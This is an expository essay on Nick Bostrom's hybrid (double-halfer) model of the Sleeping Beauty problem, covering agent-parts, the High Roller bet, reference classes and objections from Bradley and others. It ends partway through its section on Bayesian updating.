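# Bostrom's hybrid model of the Sleeping Beauty problem

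## The Sleeping Beauty problem and Bostrom's case against both standard answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology and probability theory about how a rational person should reason when she does not know what day it is. Arnold Zuboff devised examples of this kind in unpublished work, Robert Stalnaker named the problem, and Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought it to philosophers' attention. Most writers on the problem defend one of two answers, 1/3 or 1/2. Nick Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007) rejected both and proposed what he called a hybrid model. His case begins with what each standard answer implies when the numbers in the story grow.

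### The experiment

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget having woken. They also toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, and this waking feels exactly like Monday's. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes on Monday, how confident should she be of heads?

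Confidence here means credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Everyone agrees that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. The trouble starts when she wakes, because she could then be in any of three situations:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

In T1 and T2, the coin lands the same way and the same wakings take place. Only Beauty's position in that history differs. Philosophers call a claim about who, where or when one is, such as "today is Monday", a centred proposition. Beauty could know every fact about the world's history, including that the coin landed tails, and still not know whether it was Monday or Tuesday. Bostrom describes this in terms of agent-parts, which are stretches of a person's conscious life during which the evidence stays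 the same. The tails world contains two agent-parts, neither of which can tell which one it is.

Two rules are central to the debate. Under the first, the indifference principle, agent-parts in the same world who cannot tell which of them they are should give equal credence to being each one. So P(T1) = P(T2), where P is Beauty's credences on waking. Elga, David Lewis and Bostrom all accept this. The principle does not cover agent-parts in different worlds, so it does not settle how P(H1) compares with P(T1). The second rule is conditionalization, the standard Bayesian account of learning, under which one's new credence in X after learning E should equal one's old credence in X given E. This seems to require that P+(heads) = P(heads | Monday), where P+ is Beauty's credences after the researchers tell her that it is Monday.

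### Elga's third and Lewis's half

Elga begins with the equality that the indifference principle supplies, P(T1) = P(T2). He then observes that the researchers have no need to toss the coin before Monday night, since they wake Beauty on Monday in any case, and that the timing should make no difference to her credence. So suppose that they toss it on Monday night and that Beauty learns it is Monday. She is now considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. By conditionalization this must also be her earlier credence in heads given Monday:

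P(H1 | H1 or T1) = P(H1) / [P(H1) + P(T1)] = 1/2.

That holds only if P(H1) = P(T1). All three situations therefore get the same credence, and since the credences sum to 1, each gets 1/3. A thirder holds that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 on waking and 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

Oddly, on this answer Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, though she knew all along that she would wake. Elga grants that waking rules out no possible world that she had not already ruled out. On his account, her credence changes because her position in time is now relevant to the outcome of the coin toss. On Sunday, her credence in heads did not depend on whether the time was 1:01 or 1:02. On waking, she gives heads 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and 1/3 is the weighted average of the two.

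Lewis replied in 2001 that her credence should not move at all. Beauty knew that she would wake, so waking brings her no new relevant evidence, and heads stays at 1/2. The indifference principle then splits the remaining half evenly, with 1/4 for T1 and 1/4 for T2. When she learns that it is Monday she discards T2, and conditionalization gives

P+(heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Lewis accepted the result. A Lewisian halfer thus gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday, and so considers heads twice as likely as tails for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet.

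Bostrom thinks that Lewis did not justify his starting credence of 1/2. Lewis explained the rise to 2/3 by saying that Beauty gains centred evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it". But he agreed with Elga that the timing of the toss is irrelevant, so we can suppose that the coin is tossed just before Beauty wakes on Monday. Waking then also gives her centred evidence, that she is now in the period after the toss. Lewis gave no reason why the first piece of evidence should bear on the coin and the second should not, so a thirder can insist that waking is relevant evidence too.

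### The Principal Principle and the Reflection Principle

Elga's argument also has a questionable premise, that credence in heads should be 1/2 given that it is Monday. A thirder might try to derive this from the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that credence should match known objective chance. The rule has an exception for people with "inadmissible" evidence, which bears on the outcome in some way other than through its chance. Lewis was thinking of oracles and time travel, but Bostrom argues that knowledge of one's own place in time may also be inadmissible. On Lewis's theory, chances are part of a concise summary of the pattern of events in the world, and such a summary leaves out one's own location in the pattern. Knowing the chances therefore may not make centred evidence, which concerns that location, redundant. Intuitions about which evidence is admissible here are no firmer than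 intuitions about Beauty's credence in heads, so a verdict on admissibility must follow from a solution to the problem rather than serve as a premise.

Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, disagrees. Once Beauty hears that it is Monday, her evidence is that it is Monday, the coin is fair, and she is awake. The researchers' rule for waking her adds no evidence about today, because they wake her on Monday however the coin lands. She knows that she will wake tomorrow only if it lands tails, but while she has no independent information about tomorrow, this gives her no reason to raise or lower her credence in heads. The argument is good, and it makes Lewis's 2/3 hard to defend. It does less harm to Bostrom, whose model also gives heads 1/2 once Beauty learns that it is Monday. He denies that this figure determines what her conditional credence in heads given Monday should be before anyone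 tells her the day.

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is no more help. Under the simplest form of the principle, one's current credence in X, given that one will later have credence x in X, should be x. If Beauty foresees having credence 1/2 in heads once she hears that it is Monday, perhaps she should already have credence 1/2 in heads on the supposition that it is Monday. Bostrom replies that the principle fails when there is a risk of forgetting. If he knew that in a year he would have credence 1/2 that it rained today, he would have no reason to adopt that credence now, while he clearly remembers spending the day reading in the garden. Beauty expects amnesia, and on waking she cannot tell whether the drug has already affected her.

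Thirders are badly placed to appeal to Reflection. Elga presented the problem as a counterexample to it, since on Sunday Beauty gives heads 1/2 while being certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Winkler's *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* shows that Reflection can also fail without amnesia. In Fred's town, a siren sounds at exactly seven if snow has closed the schools. Fred wakes much earlier, without a clock, and puts the chance of a closure at 1/2. As the silence goes on, his estimate drops, perhaps to 1/3 by 6:59, because for all he knows seven has already passed. Fred can foresee this drop but has no reason to lower his estimate in advance, because he will not know that it is 6:59 when it is.

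### A million awakenings

With neither principle available, Bostrom tests the two views by their consequences. Extreme Sleeping Beauty is the same as the original problem, except that tails leads to a million further awakenings instead of one. Beauty might now find herself in any of 1,000,002 situations, one with heads and 1,000,001 with tails. The thirder's reasoning makes them all equally likely, so on waking Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/1,000,002.

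Bostrom calls this excessive confidence that a fair coin, yet to be tossed, will land tails. This is a little unfair to the thirder, because although the coin may be untossed, Beauty does not know that it is. By her own estimate, she is almost certainly somewhere in the long run of tails awakenings and the coin has already been tossed. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in tails returns to 1/2.

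Lewisian halfers have no such excuse. On waking, they assign 1/2 to heads and divide the other 1/2 equally among the 1,000,001 tails awakenings. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out all but one of those awakenings, and her credence in heads rises to 1,000,001/1,000,002. She is then almost certain of heads, even though she knows that the coin is fair and may even know that it has not been tossed yet.

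### Doppelgangers and the presumptuous philosopher

Thirders face more serious trouble when the extra awakenings belong to other people. In Beauty and Doppelganger, Beauty never wakes again after Monday. If the coin lands tails, the researchers create another person and wake her on Tuesday, with apparent memories and experiences just like Beauty's on Monday. When Beauty wakes, she has three possibilities to consider: she is Beauty and the coin lands heads, she is Beauty and it lands tails, or she is the doppelganger and it lands tails. Reasoning like Elga's makes the three equally likely and gives heads a probability of 1/3. With a million doppelgangers, heads again gets 1/1,000,002.

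Bostrom replaces the coin with any proposition to which Beauty gives a prior credence of 1/2, such as that the trillionth digit of π is even. If N doppelgangers of Beauty will be created just in case the proposition is true, the thirder's reasoning gives its negation a credence of 1/(N + 2). In general, this reasoning weights each hypothesis by the number of agent-parts just like oneself that would exist if it were true. This comes close to the Self-Indication Assumption, the view that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Philosophers first introduced that assumption to block the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end fairly soon. Bostrom thinks the assumption may be worse than the argument it was meant to block.

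Bostrom argues against the thirder answer with the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. Theoretical considerations favour neither, but a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. The example applies to thirders in particular once we add that the theories also differ in the number of agent-parts whose situation is indistinguishable from one's own.

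Bostrom argues that this problem also arises in real cosmology. Cosmologists do not know whether the universe is finite or infinite. If it is infinite then, with probability one, it contains infinitely many agent-parts indistinguishable from any given reader. A thirder would therefore have infinitely strong evidence for an infinite universe before anyone took a measurement, and two centuries of observations favoring a finite universe would not change the thirder's conclusion.

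Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton resist this argument. They argue that duplicated people should be treated differently from duplicated awakenings of one person, which would limit thirder reasoning to duplicated awakenings. Bostrom replies that Extreme Sleeping Beauty involves only one person, and that a physical theory could in principle have implications for how many awakenings a single person should expect. Ackermans similarly suggests that the indifference principle may apply to uncertainty about when one is but not about who one is. Beauty could then remain certain that she is Beauty, and her credence in heads would stay at 1/2 in the doppelganger case without undermining the thirder's answer to the original problem.

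Ackermans also challenges the intuition directly by changing the story. In the new version, the researchers create all million doppelgangers on Sunday night regardless of the coin toss, but wake them only if it lands tails. Beauty and each doppelganger have a lucid dream on the morning before their possible awakening. The dreamer cannot tell which of the 1,000,001 she is, so she should be nearly certain that she is a doppelganger and will therefore wake only on tails. If she then wakes, it seems quite reasonable for her to be nearly certain of tails. Her probability for heads is exactly 1/1,000,002, the same number that was supposed to be absurd.

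This shows that the number alone is no objection. It is less clear that it rescues the thirder from the Presumptuous Philosopher. The intuition weakens in the new story because the doppelgangers exist either way and the coin determines only who wakes. In the physics case, the additional observers do not exist if the smaller theory is true, and one can never wonder whether one is among them while both theories are still possible. Someone who thinks this difference matters can accept everything Ackermans says about the sleeping doppelgangers and still object to the philosopher. Ackermans would reply that intuitions about such remote cases deserve little trust, which is fair, though Bostrom's point about cosmology makes this case less remote than most.

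### Beauty the High Roller

Lewisian halfers escape the Presumptuous Philosopher, since for them waking does not favour hypotheses with more awakenings. Their difficulty comes on Monday, and Bostrom builds a bet around it. Beauty wakes on Monday, spends an hour not knowing the day, and then receives an offer that the researchers make only on that first Monday. They will toss a fair coin ten times. If it lands heads all ten times, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. If it lands tails even once, she loses $100,000, and they put her through a million days of amnesia and reawakening. (The paper's lead-in attaches the further awakenings to ten heads, but the argument works only with the condition stated here.)

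The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. On the plain chances, then, the bet is worth

(1/1,024) × $1,000 − (1,023/1,024) × $100,000 ≈ −$99,901.

Beauty is about to decline when Lewis's ghost appears and explains what follows from his view. If the coin lands heads ten times, all her waking time falls on Monday. If it does not, Monday is a tiny fraction of her waking life, which Bostrom sets at 2/1,000,002. (The 2 presumably counts the hour before the offer and the time after it as separate agent-parts.) Finding that it is Monday is therefore about 500,000 times more probable on ten heads than on any other result. That easily outweighs prior odds of 1,023 to 1 against:

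P(ten heads | Monday) = (1/1,024) / [(1/1,024) + (2/1,000,002) × (1,023/1,024)] ≈ 0.998.

At a credence of 99.8%, the bet has an expected value of 0.998 × $1,000 − 0.002 × $100,000, or about $798, so the ghost advises her to take it. Bostrom thinks it would be crazy to take that advice.

The example adds more than a bet to Extreme Sleeping Beauty. Beauty's chance of winning depends on ten ordinary tosses that have not happened yet, and her only reason for optimism is that losing would have unpleasant consequences lasting a million days. Since the researchers offer the bet once and she knows what day it is, a Lewisian cannot explain away the advice to bet by pointing to repeated bets or confusion about the time. Thirders avoid the problem because, on learning that it is Monday, they return to a credence of 1/1,024 in winning and decline the bet.

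Bostrom concludes that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, to avoid the philosopher's presumption, and should still be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, to avoid the ghost's advice.

### Where opinion stands

Winkler judged the thirder position the leading view, and Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, says that most published positions are thirder. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), a review of problems in physics, also argues that the answer is 1/3 because being awake is new and relevant information for Beauty.

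Lewis's position has nonetheless found new defenders. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, keeps Lewis's figures of 1/2 and 2/3 and rejects Elga's step from Monday to P(H1) = P(T1). If the coin is tossed on Monday night, a Beauty who hears that it is Monday also learns that the coin has not been tossed yet. She would not learn this if it had been tossed on Sunday. Lewis thought the timing irrelevant. Zhang's calculation for the Sunday toss also begins by giving H1 a credence of 1/2, which thirders dispute.

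Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3 but denies that she should believe accordingly. Schwarz argues that a person who is going to lose information cannot meet the standards of ideal rationality. On Sunday she should instead choose the way of updating with the best expected accuracy, averaged over the occasions when she will use it, and this yields Lewis's numbers. Ackermans objects that the result depends on what the researchers erase from Beauty's memory. In Schwarz's version, they erase Monday only if the coin lands tails. If they erase it either way, as in Lewis's version, the same method gives heads 1/3 on waking, and if they also erase a Tuesday waking, as in Elga's, it gives 3/7.

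Ackermans also uses dreams to argue directly against Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday. While dreaming, she has learned nothing that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, but part of that credence goes to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Waking rules out only that possibility, so conditionalizing lowers her credence in heads below 1/2, and to exactly 1/3 if she gave equal credence to all four combinations of day and outcome while dreaming. A Lewisian who conditionalizes on "it is Monday" can hardly refuse to conditionalize on "they have woken me today". The remaining reply is that a Beauty who dreams should end up with a different credence from one who does not, but it is hard to see what evidence about the coin a dream could supply.

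Bostrom rejects both standard answers. He is a double halfer, which means he gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. This position has also been criticized recently, for instance in Ackermans's *A double-halfer embarrassment* (2025). Double halfers avoid Lewis's conclusion that the probability of heads rises to 2/3 when Beauty learns that it is Monday, but they have to explain why conditionalization does not lead her there.

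## How the hybrid model assigns and changes credences

Thirders in effect give each possible awakening the full prior probability of its world, so tails gets a higher credence than heads only because its world contains more awakenings. Bostrom's model corrects this bias by dividing each awakening's weight by the number of awakenings in its world that Beauty cannot tell apart.

### The credence rule

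The rule is to take the prior probability of each possible world and divide it equally among the agent-parts there that share one's evidence. For an agent-part a in a world w,

P(I am a) = P(w) / n(w),

where P(w) is the world's prior probability and n(w) is the number of agent-parts in it with one's present evidence. A world with no such agent-parts drops out, and the probabilities of the others are scaled up to sum to 1. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that all agent-parts last equally long and that the only ones in the world are Beauty's during the experiment.

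Call the agent-part in the heads world h1 and the two in the tails world t1 and t2. H1 is then the centred proposition "I am now h1", and likewise for T1 and T2. When Beauty wakes, the rule gives

P(H1) = 1/2, P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4.

Beauty's credences in the tails awakenings add up to 1/2, however many there are. Waking is therefore not evidence for the world with more awakenings, so the model avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion.

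So far this is Lewis's assignment, including P(heads | Monday) = 2/3. If Beauty adopted her conditional credences on learning that it was Monday, she would accept the High Roller's bet. Bostrom therefore wants P+(heads) to be 1/2, so he has to explain how her credence in heads can be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, when her earlier credence in heads conditional on Monday was 2/3.

### Five agent-parts

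His explanation is that H1, T1 and T2 do not exhaust the possibilities. If the researchers are going to tell Beauty on Monday what day it is, the two worlds contain five agent-parts:

- Heads world: h1, h1m.
- Tails world: t1, t1m, t2.

The letter m marks an agent-part that knows it is Monday. On waking, Beauty knows that nobody has told her the day, so she knows she is h1, t1 or t2, and her credences are as before. Once the researchers tell her it is Monday, she knows she is h1m or t1m. She then gives H1 and T1 a credence of zero, because each is the hypothesis that she is an agent-part that does not know the day.

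The figure of 2/3 was her credence in heads given "H1 or T1". What she has learned is "H1M or T1M", that she is now h1m or t1m, which is a different proposition. Applying the rule to her new evidence is easy, since each world contains exactly one agent-part that has it. All of the heads world's probability goes to h1m and all of the tails world's to t1m, so

P+(H1M) = P+(T1M) = 1/2,

and P+(heads) = 1/2. A million later awakenings would change nothing, because nobody who wakes on those days knows that it is Monday. Bostrom introduces this figure as a constraint that the High Roller case imposes, but his rule also yields it.

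One might still ask what credence Beauty had in heads, before she heard the day, conditional on being h1m or t1m. By the ratio definition of conditional probability it is

P(heads and (H1M or T1M)) / P(H1M or T1M).

The denominator is zero because she was certain she was neither of them. The conditional credence is therefore undefined, and Bostrom thinks it should be. (He assumes that agent-parts always know what their evidence is. A Beauty who was unsure whether anyone had told her the day would not give this possibility zero.) P+ cannot conflict with an earlier credence that has no value. But this would also be true if P+(heads) were 2/3 or 9/10, so the reason for choosing 1/2 has to come from the rule or from the High Roller.

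### When the usual formula holds

Bostrom then generalizes. Whenever someone learns E, we can distinguish the earlier agent-part α−, which lacks this evidence, from the later agent-part α+, which has it. The usual formula, P+(X) = P(X | E), is correct only if

P(X | E and I am α−) = P+(X | E and I am α+).

For Beauty, with X as heads and E as "it is Monday", the left side of the usual formula is 2/3 and the right side is 1/2. Bostrom calls the formula elliptical because it leaves out the change in which agent-part one is. The omission is usually harmless. Suppose a friend rolls a die behind a screen and says that the number is even. There are six possible worlds, each with one agent-part waiting for the news, and three of them contain an agent-part who hears "even". Under Bostrom's rule, the credence in a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which matches the formula.

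Bostrom says only that the change is irrelevant in ordinary cases and can matter in special ones, but his rule implies which cases are special. Before one learns E, a world's weight given E is its prior probability multiplied by the fraction of the uninformed agent-parts there for whom E is true. Conditionalization keeps this weight after one learns E, while Bostrom's rule uses the world's prior probability, provided that someone in it has the new evidence. The two methods agree if the fraction is the same in every remaining world, as it is for "The number is even", which is true for everyone in a given world or for no one. "It is Monday" is true for all the uninformed agent-parts in the heads world but only half of those in the tails world, so conditionalization halves the weight of tails, while Bostrom's rule leaves it at its prior probability.

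### Sampling from a reference class

The 2007 paper states the rule without a general theory behind it, but Bostrom had already proposed one, the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). It says that one should reason as if one's present agent-part (called an "observer-moment" in the book) were a random sample from all agent-parts in its reference class. To apply it, one multiplies each world's prior probability by the fraction of its reference-class members that have one's evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

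If the reference class contains only agent-parts with exactly one's present evidence, the fraction of the class with that evidence is 1 in every world that contains any of them. These worlds therefore keep their relative probabilities. Beauty's credence in heads is then 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, as in the hybrid model. The model thus amounts to sampling from the narrowest possible reference class, though Bostrom (2007) does not describe it that way.

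A class containing all five agent-parts gives different answers. On waking, Beauty's evidence belongs to one of the two agent-parts in the heads world and two of the three in the tails world, so her credence in heads is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 2/3) = 3/7.

After she learns the day, her evidence belongs to one of two in the heads world and one of three in the tails world:

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

With this wider class, conditionalization works normally. On waking, Beauty's credence in heads given Monday is already 3/5, because h1 and h1m have the same weight, as do t1 and t1m. The mismatch in the hybrid model arises because Beauty switches to a new reference class when she hears the day. Without that switch, however, the High Roller problem returns. If tails leads to a million further awakenings, Beauty's credence in heads on Monday is 500,001/500,002 under the wide class.

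*Anthropic Bias* defends this kind of switch with a thought experiment called Incubator. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded one. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. Conditionalizing on having a black beard would lower a person's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Bostrom replies that a person in the light has learned the colour of his beard but no longer has the information that he is in the first hour, and that "this agent-part has a black beard" now refers to a different agent-part. If the people in the light form reference classes of their own, the black-bearded one can keep his credence at 1/2. The 2007 argument about h1 and h1m has the same structure.

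In the book, though, Beauty's waking credence in heads depends on her reference class. With the narrowest class, it is 1/2. If the class includes all her agent-parts, counting those on Sunday, it is 2/5. If the class also includes a great many people outside the experiment, whose number does not depend on the coin, it approaches 1/3. Bostrom concluded that the problem as usually stated does not determine the answer. In the 2007 paper, he settles on 1/2 for a single run of the experiment, the same answer as with the narrowest class.

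### Evidence in a very large world

This is awkward because *Anthropic Bias* argues, on cosmological grounds, that nobody should use the narrowest reference class. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) noted that the cosmological theories most favoured at the time implied an infinite world. A large enough world will contain observers with almost any given experience, including "freak observers" formed by random physical processes, whose observations are delusions.

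Suppose one theory of such a world holds that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, and another holds that it is 3.1. Both imply that somebody somewhere observes 2.7, but on the first theory almost everyone does, while on the second only a few deluded observers do. Our observation of 2.7 should therefore strongly favour the first theory. It cannot do so if we use the narrowest reference class, because that class contains only people with exactly our evidence, all of whom observe 2.7 on either theory. Both theories would keep their prior odds after this or any other measurement.

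The problem also arises in finite cases without freak observers. In another of the book's examples, three people are in separate rooms, and two theories about their beards are equally likely. Two people have black beards and one has a white beard under the first theory, and the reverse is true under the second. Someone who finds that he has a black beard should give the first theory a credence of 2/3. The hybrid rule gives it 1/2, because it divides the first theory's probability between the two black-bearded people and then adds the halves together.

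The rule allows some learning, since it eliminates any world in which nobody has one's evidence. One can learn a lot this way if the world is small. But if the competing theories all describe worlds large enough to contain every observation, the rule eliminates none of them.

Bostrom knew that a solution had to accommodate science. In his notes to a list of *Preprints*, he complains that some work on Sleeping Beauty would have benefited from checking its solutions against cosmology. In the 2007 paper, he says that its indifference principle is a special case of a somewhat stronger one that many scientific inferences seem to need. But he does not say how the hybrid model would work under the stronger principle.

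*Anthropic Bias* suggests that the problem could be fixed by widening the reference class slightly to include agent-parts whose experiences differ a little from one's own. If the temperature is 2.7, observers cluster tightly around that reading. If it is 3.1, the deluded observers are scattered over many readings, and only a small share of those in the wider class have exactly our evidence. Our evidence then favours 2.7, as it should. Bostrom could adopt such a class for Beauty and still separate agent-parts who know the day from those who do not, which would preserve his two answers of 1/2.

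He would then need a reason to put physicists with different temperature readings in the same reference class but put Beauty in different classes before and after she hears the day. In the book, Bostrom requires that such divisions follow relevant differences. He also suggests that agent-parts belong together if they are applying the same rule of reasoning, so people who already know the outcome might form a separate class. This hardly helps, because after Beauty learns that it is Monday, she still does not know how the coin lands. Bostrom suspects that some subjective choice of reference class will always remain, much as reasonable people can start from different prior probabilities. This would make 1/2 a permissible answer for Beauty, but in the 2007 paper he argues that it is the one she should give.

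### The long-run frequency argument

Thirders also argue from frequencies. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of Beauty's awakenings will occur in runs where the coin lands heads. If she bets on heads at even odds every time she wakes, she can expect to lose about two-thirds of her bets. This seems to show that her credence in heads should be 1/3.

Bostrom points out that the argument requires a bet at every awakening. If Beauty knew that the researchers offered bets only on Mondays, she would learn the day from an offer, and her credence of 1/2 would match the proportion of bets that she wins. When she does bet at every awakening, a halfer might complain that the test is unfair because the coin determines how many bets she makes. Bostrom has some sympathy with this complaint for a single run. The same test would vindicate the Presumptuous Philosopher, since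 the theory with more observers would also produce more bets. But Bostrom thinks the complaint fails for a long series of runs, in which the total number of bets hardly varies. He accepts that Beauty's credence should be close to 1/3 in such a series, and he argues that the hybrid model gives the same result.

Bostrom begins with a case that involves no chance. In Three Thousand Weeks, the researchers wake Beauty once in every odd-numbered week, on Monday, and twice in every even-numbered week, on Monday and Tuesday. They erase her memory of each awakening. There are 1,500 awakenings in odd weeks and 3,000 in even weeks. Beauty knows all this, so there is only one possible world, and the rule divides its probability equally among 4,500 agent-parts. Her credence that the week is odd is therefore 1/3. It rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and here conditionalization gives the same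 result.

All of these awakenings actually happen, whereas in the original problem either h1 exists or t1 and t2 do. Bostrom objects that thirders spread credence evenly over actual and merely possible agent-parts. He accepts counting agent-parts equally when all of them are actual.

### Two runs and many

Repeating the original experiment gives results between these two cases. Suppose that the researchers run it twice, in consecutive weeks, and Beauty cannot tell which week it is. "Heads" now means that the coin landed heads in the current week's run. There are four possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/4:

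| Coin in week 1, week 2 | Awakenings | Credence in each | Awakenings in a heads week |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2 | 1/8 | 2 |
| heads, tails | 3 | 1/12 | 1 |
| tails, heads | 3 | 1/12 | 1 |
| tails, tails | 4 | 1/16 | 0 |

Adding up the credences for awakenings in heads weeks gives

P(heads) = 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12.

In heads weeks Beauty wakes only on Monday, so her credence that the coin landed heads and it is Monday is 5/12. Her total credence in Monday is 17/24, so P(heads | Monday) = (5/12) / (17/24) = 10/17. Once the researchers tell her that it is Monday, she applies the rule to the agent-parts who know this. Each of the four possible worlds contains two of them, one in each week, so she assigns each of the eight a credence of 1/8. Four of them are in heads weeks, so P+(heads) = 1/2.

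More generally, if k of N tosses land heads, there are 2N − k awakenings, k of them in heads weeks. The waking credence in heads is the average of k/(2N − k) over all possible sequences of tosses. It is 1/2 for one run, 5/12 for two, 31/80 for three, about 0.349 for ten and about 0.335 for a hundred. In a long series, about half the tosses will almost certainly land heads, so the case comes to resemble Three Thousand Weeks. The credence in heads given Monday also falls, towards 1/2, so the difference between P and P+ shrinks towards zero.

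Bostrom can therefore accept the frequencies in a long series without accepting 1/3 for a single run. But Beauty's credence about this week's coin then depends on how many other runs there are, even though the tosses are independent. His rule also has an odd consequence that he does not discuss. Suppose that, in a long series, the researchers tell Beauty which week it is but not which day. If the coin lands heads that week, one agent-part has this evidence, and if it lands tails, two do. Dividing and recombining the probabilities as before gives heads 1/2, whichever week they name. Beauty therefore wakes with a credence of about 1/3 in heads, knowing that any week number she hears will raise it to 1/2, although she forgets nothing in between.

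The repeated case also arises if the universe is infinite, because Beauty's experiment is then almost certainly one of infinitely many like it, with coins that land both ways. The rule cannot divide a probability among infinitely many agent-parts, but *Anthropic Bias* suggests comparing their densities in space. By that measure, a third of the awakenings should be in heads runs. So even on Bostrom's model, a Beauty who is sure that she lives in such a universe should give heads a credence of 1/3 when she wakes.

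## Whether the model is consistent with Bayesian updating

Bostrom maintains that Beauty's move from P(heads | Monday) = 2/3 to P+(heads) = 1/2 only appears to violate conditionalization, because she has become a different agent-part in the meantime. Pust, however, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, takes double halfers to deny that Beauty must conditionalize on its being Monday. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, says that they have to redefine conditional probability.

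### Learning that one has learned

Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*, defends Lewis's answers and objects that anyone could use Bostrom's defence. Whoever learns something also learns that they have learned it. When a friend rolls a hidden die and announces that the number is even, you too become an agent-part who has heard the news, though you were previously certain that you were not one. If that is enough to set aside your earlier credence in a six given an even number, you could adopt any credence you like.

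Bostrom answers that the change of agent-part matters only in special cases. But his condition for when the usual formula holds can't help anyone work out what credence the later agent-part should have, because checking the condition requires knowing that credence first. Bradley concludes that Bostrom has no principle and picks whatever credences avoid awkward results in thought experiments.

That is too harsh, because Bostrom does have his credence rule, which gets the die right and implies which cases are special. If nobody forgets anything, these all involve a possible world with several agent-parts who share one's evidence before the news arrives. Such worlds may be rare. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, points out that someone unsure whether it is 7:00 or 7:05 is usually unsure how long ago they last looked at a clock. The two times then belong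 to different possible worlds, with one agent-part in each. (If the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of everyone, the special cases are everywhere.)

But then the credence rule is doing all the work, and it calculates Beauty's credences afresh without consulting what she believed a minute ago.

Bradley's further argument begins by granting that learning something can differ from learning that one has learned it. In an example from Colin Howson, a man thinks that if his wife were unfaithful, he would never know. So his credence that he does not know, conditional on her being unfaithful, is high. When he finds out, he is nearly certain that he knows. This is consistent with conditionalization because he has learned both that she is unfaithful and that he has found out, and his earlier credence in not knowing, conditional on both facts, was close to zero.

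The additional fact matters here because the man's belief is about his own knowledge. Heads is not about Beauty's knowledge, so Bradley argues that the additional fact could matter to her only if the coin were correlated with her awareness of what she knows. Suppose that she hears it is Monday, raises her credence in heads to 2/3, and then notices that she believes it is Monday. For this to bring her back to 1/2, she would have to be twice as likely to notice if the coin lands tails, and nothing in the story suggests that she is.

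Bradley also considers a Beauty who knew all along that she would notice. She has nothing left to learn about what the world is like, and a change in her credence would violate what Bradley calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. She is like a rollercoaster passenger who can see the top of the loop and is certain of reaching it. When the passenger gets there, she gains a new belief about where she is, but it should not change her opinion about what the world is like.

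Bostrom can reject both descriptions. He assumes that agent-parts know what their evidence is, so in his model Beauty never believes that it is Monday without knowing that she believes it. The number of agent-parts in the tails world who share her evidence falls from two to one, but her credence does not go to 2/3 and then back to 1/2.

This reply does not answer a simpler objection. On waking, Beauty is certain that she is not yet an agent-part who knows the day, but she can still ask whether she soon will be. Her credence that she will is 3/4, the sum of her credences in H1 and T1, so her credence in heads given that she will is well defined and equals (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. A forum post, *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, points out that a person can draw inferences at one moment from its known relation to an earlier one. If you knew a second ago that it was twelve o'clock, you can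 infer that it is now 12:00:01, even though "it is twelve o'clock" is no longer true. Beauty can likewise turn "they will soon tell me" into "they have just told me", and if she does, her credence in heads should be 2/3.

### Whether the earlier and later Beauty disagree

The earlier Beauty gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the supposition that she will soon hear it is Monday. The later Beauty, who knows that the supposition was true, gives heads 1/2. She seems to disagree with her earlier self, even though both are in the same world, start from the same prior probabilities and use the same rule. This may seem to conflict with Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem.

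The theorem concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities over the same set of possible states and who each conditionalize on their own information. Suppose their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, so that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Then the two probabilities must be equal, even if the people have different information.

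The theorem does not apply here. The earlier Beauty does not know whether it is Monday, so she does not know whether there will be a later Beauty who has heard that it is. Also, both have credence 1/2 in heads. They differ only over what the earlier Beauty should have believed on a supposition, which the theorem does not cover.

The idea of a shared prior is still useful, because it shows in what sense the hybrid model is Bayesian. Suppose we assign a prior probability to being each of the five agent-parts and then conditionalize on Beauty's present evidence:

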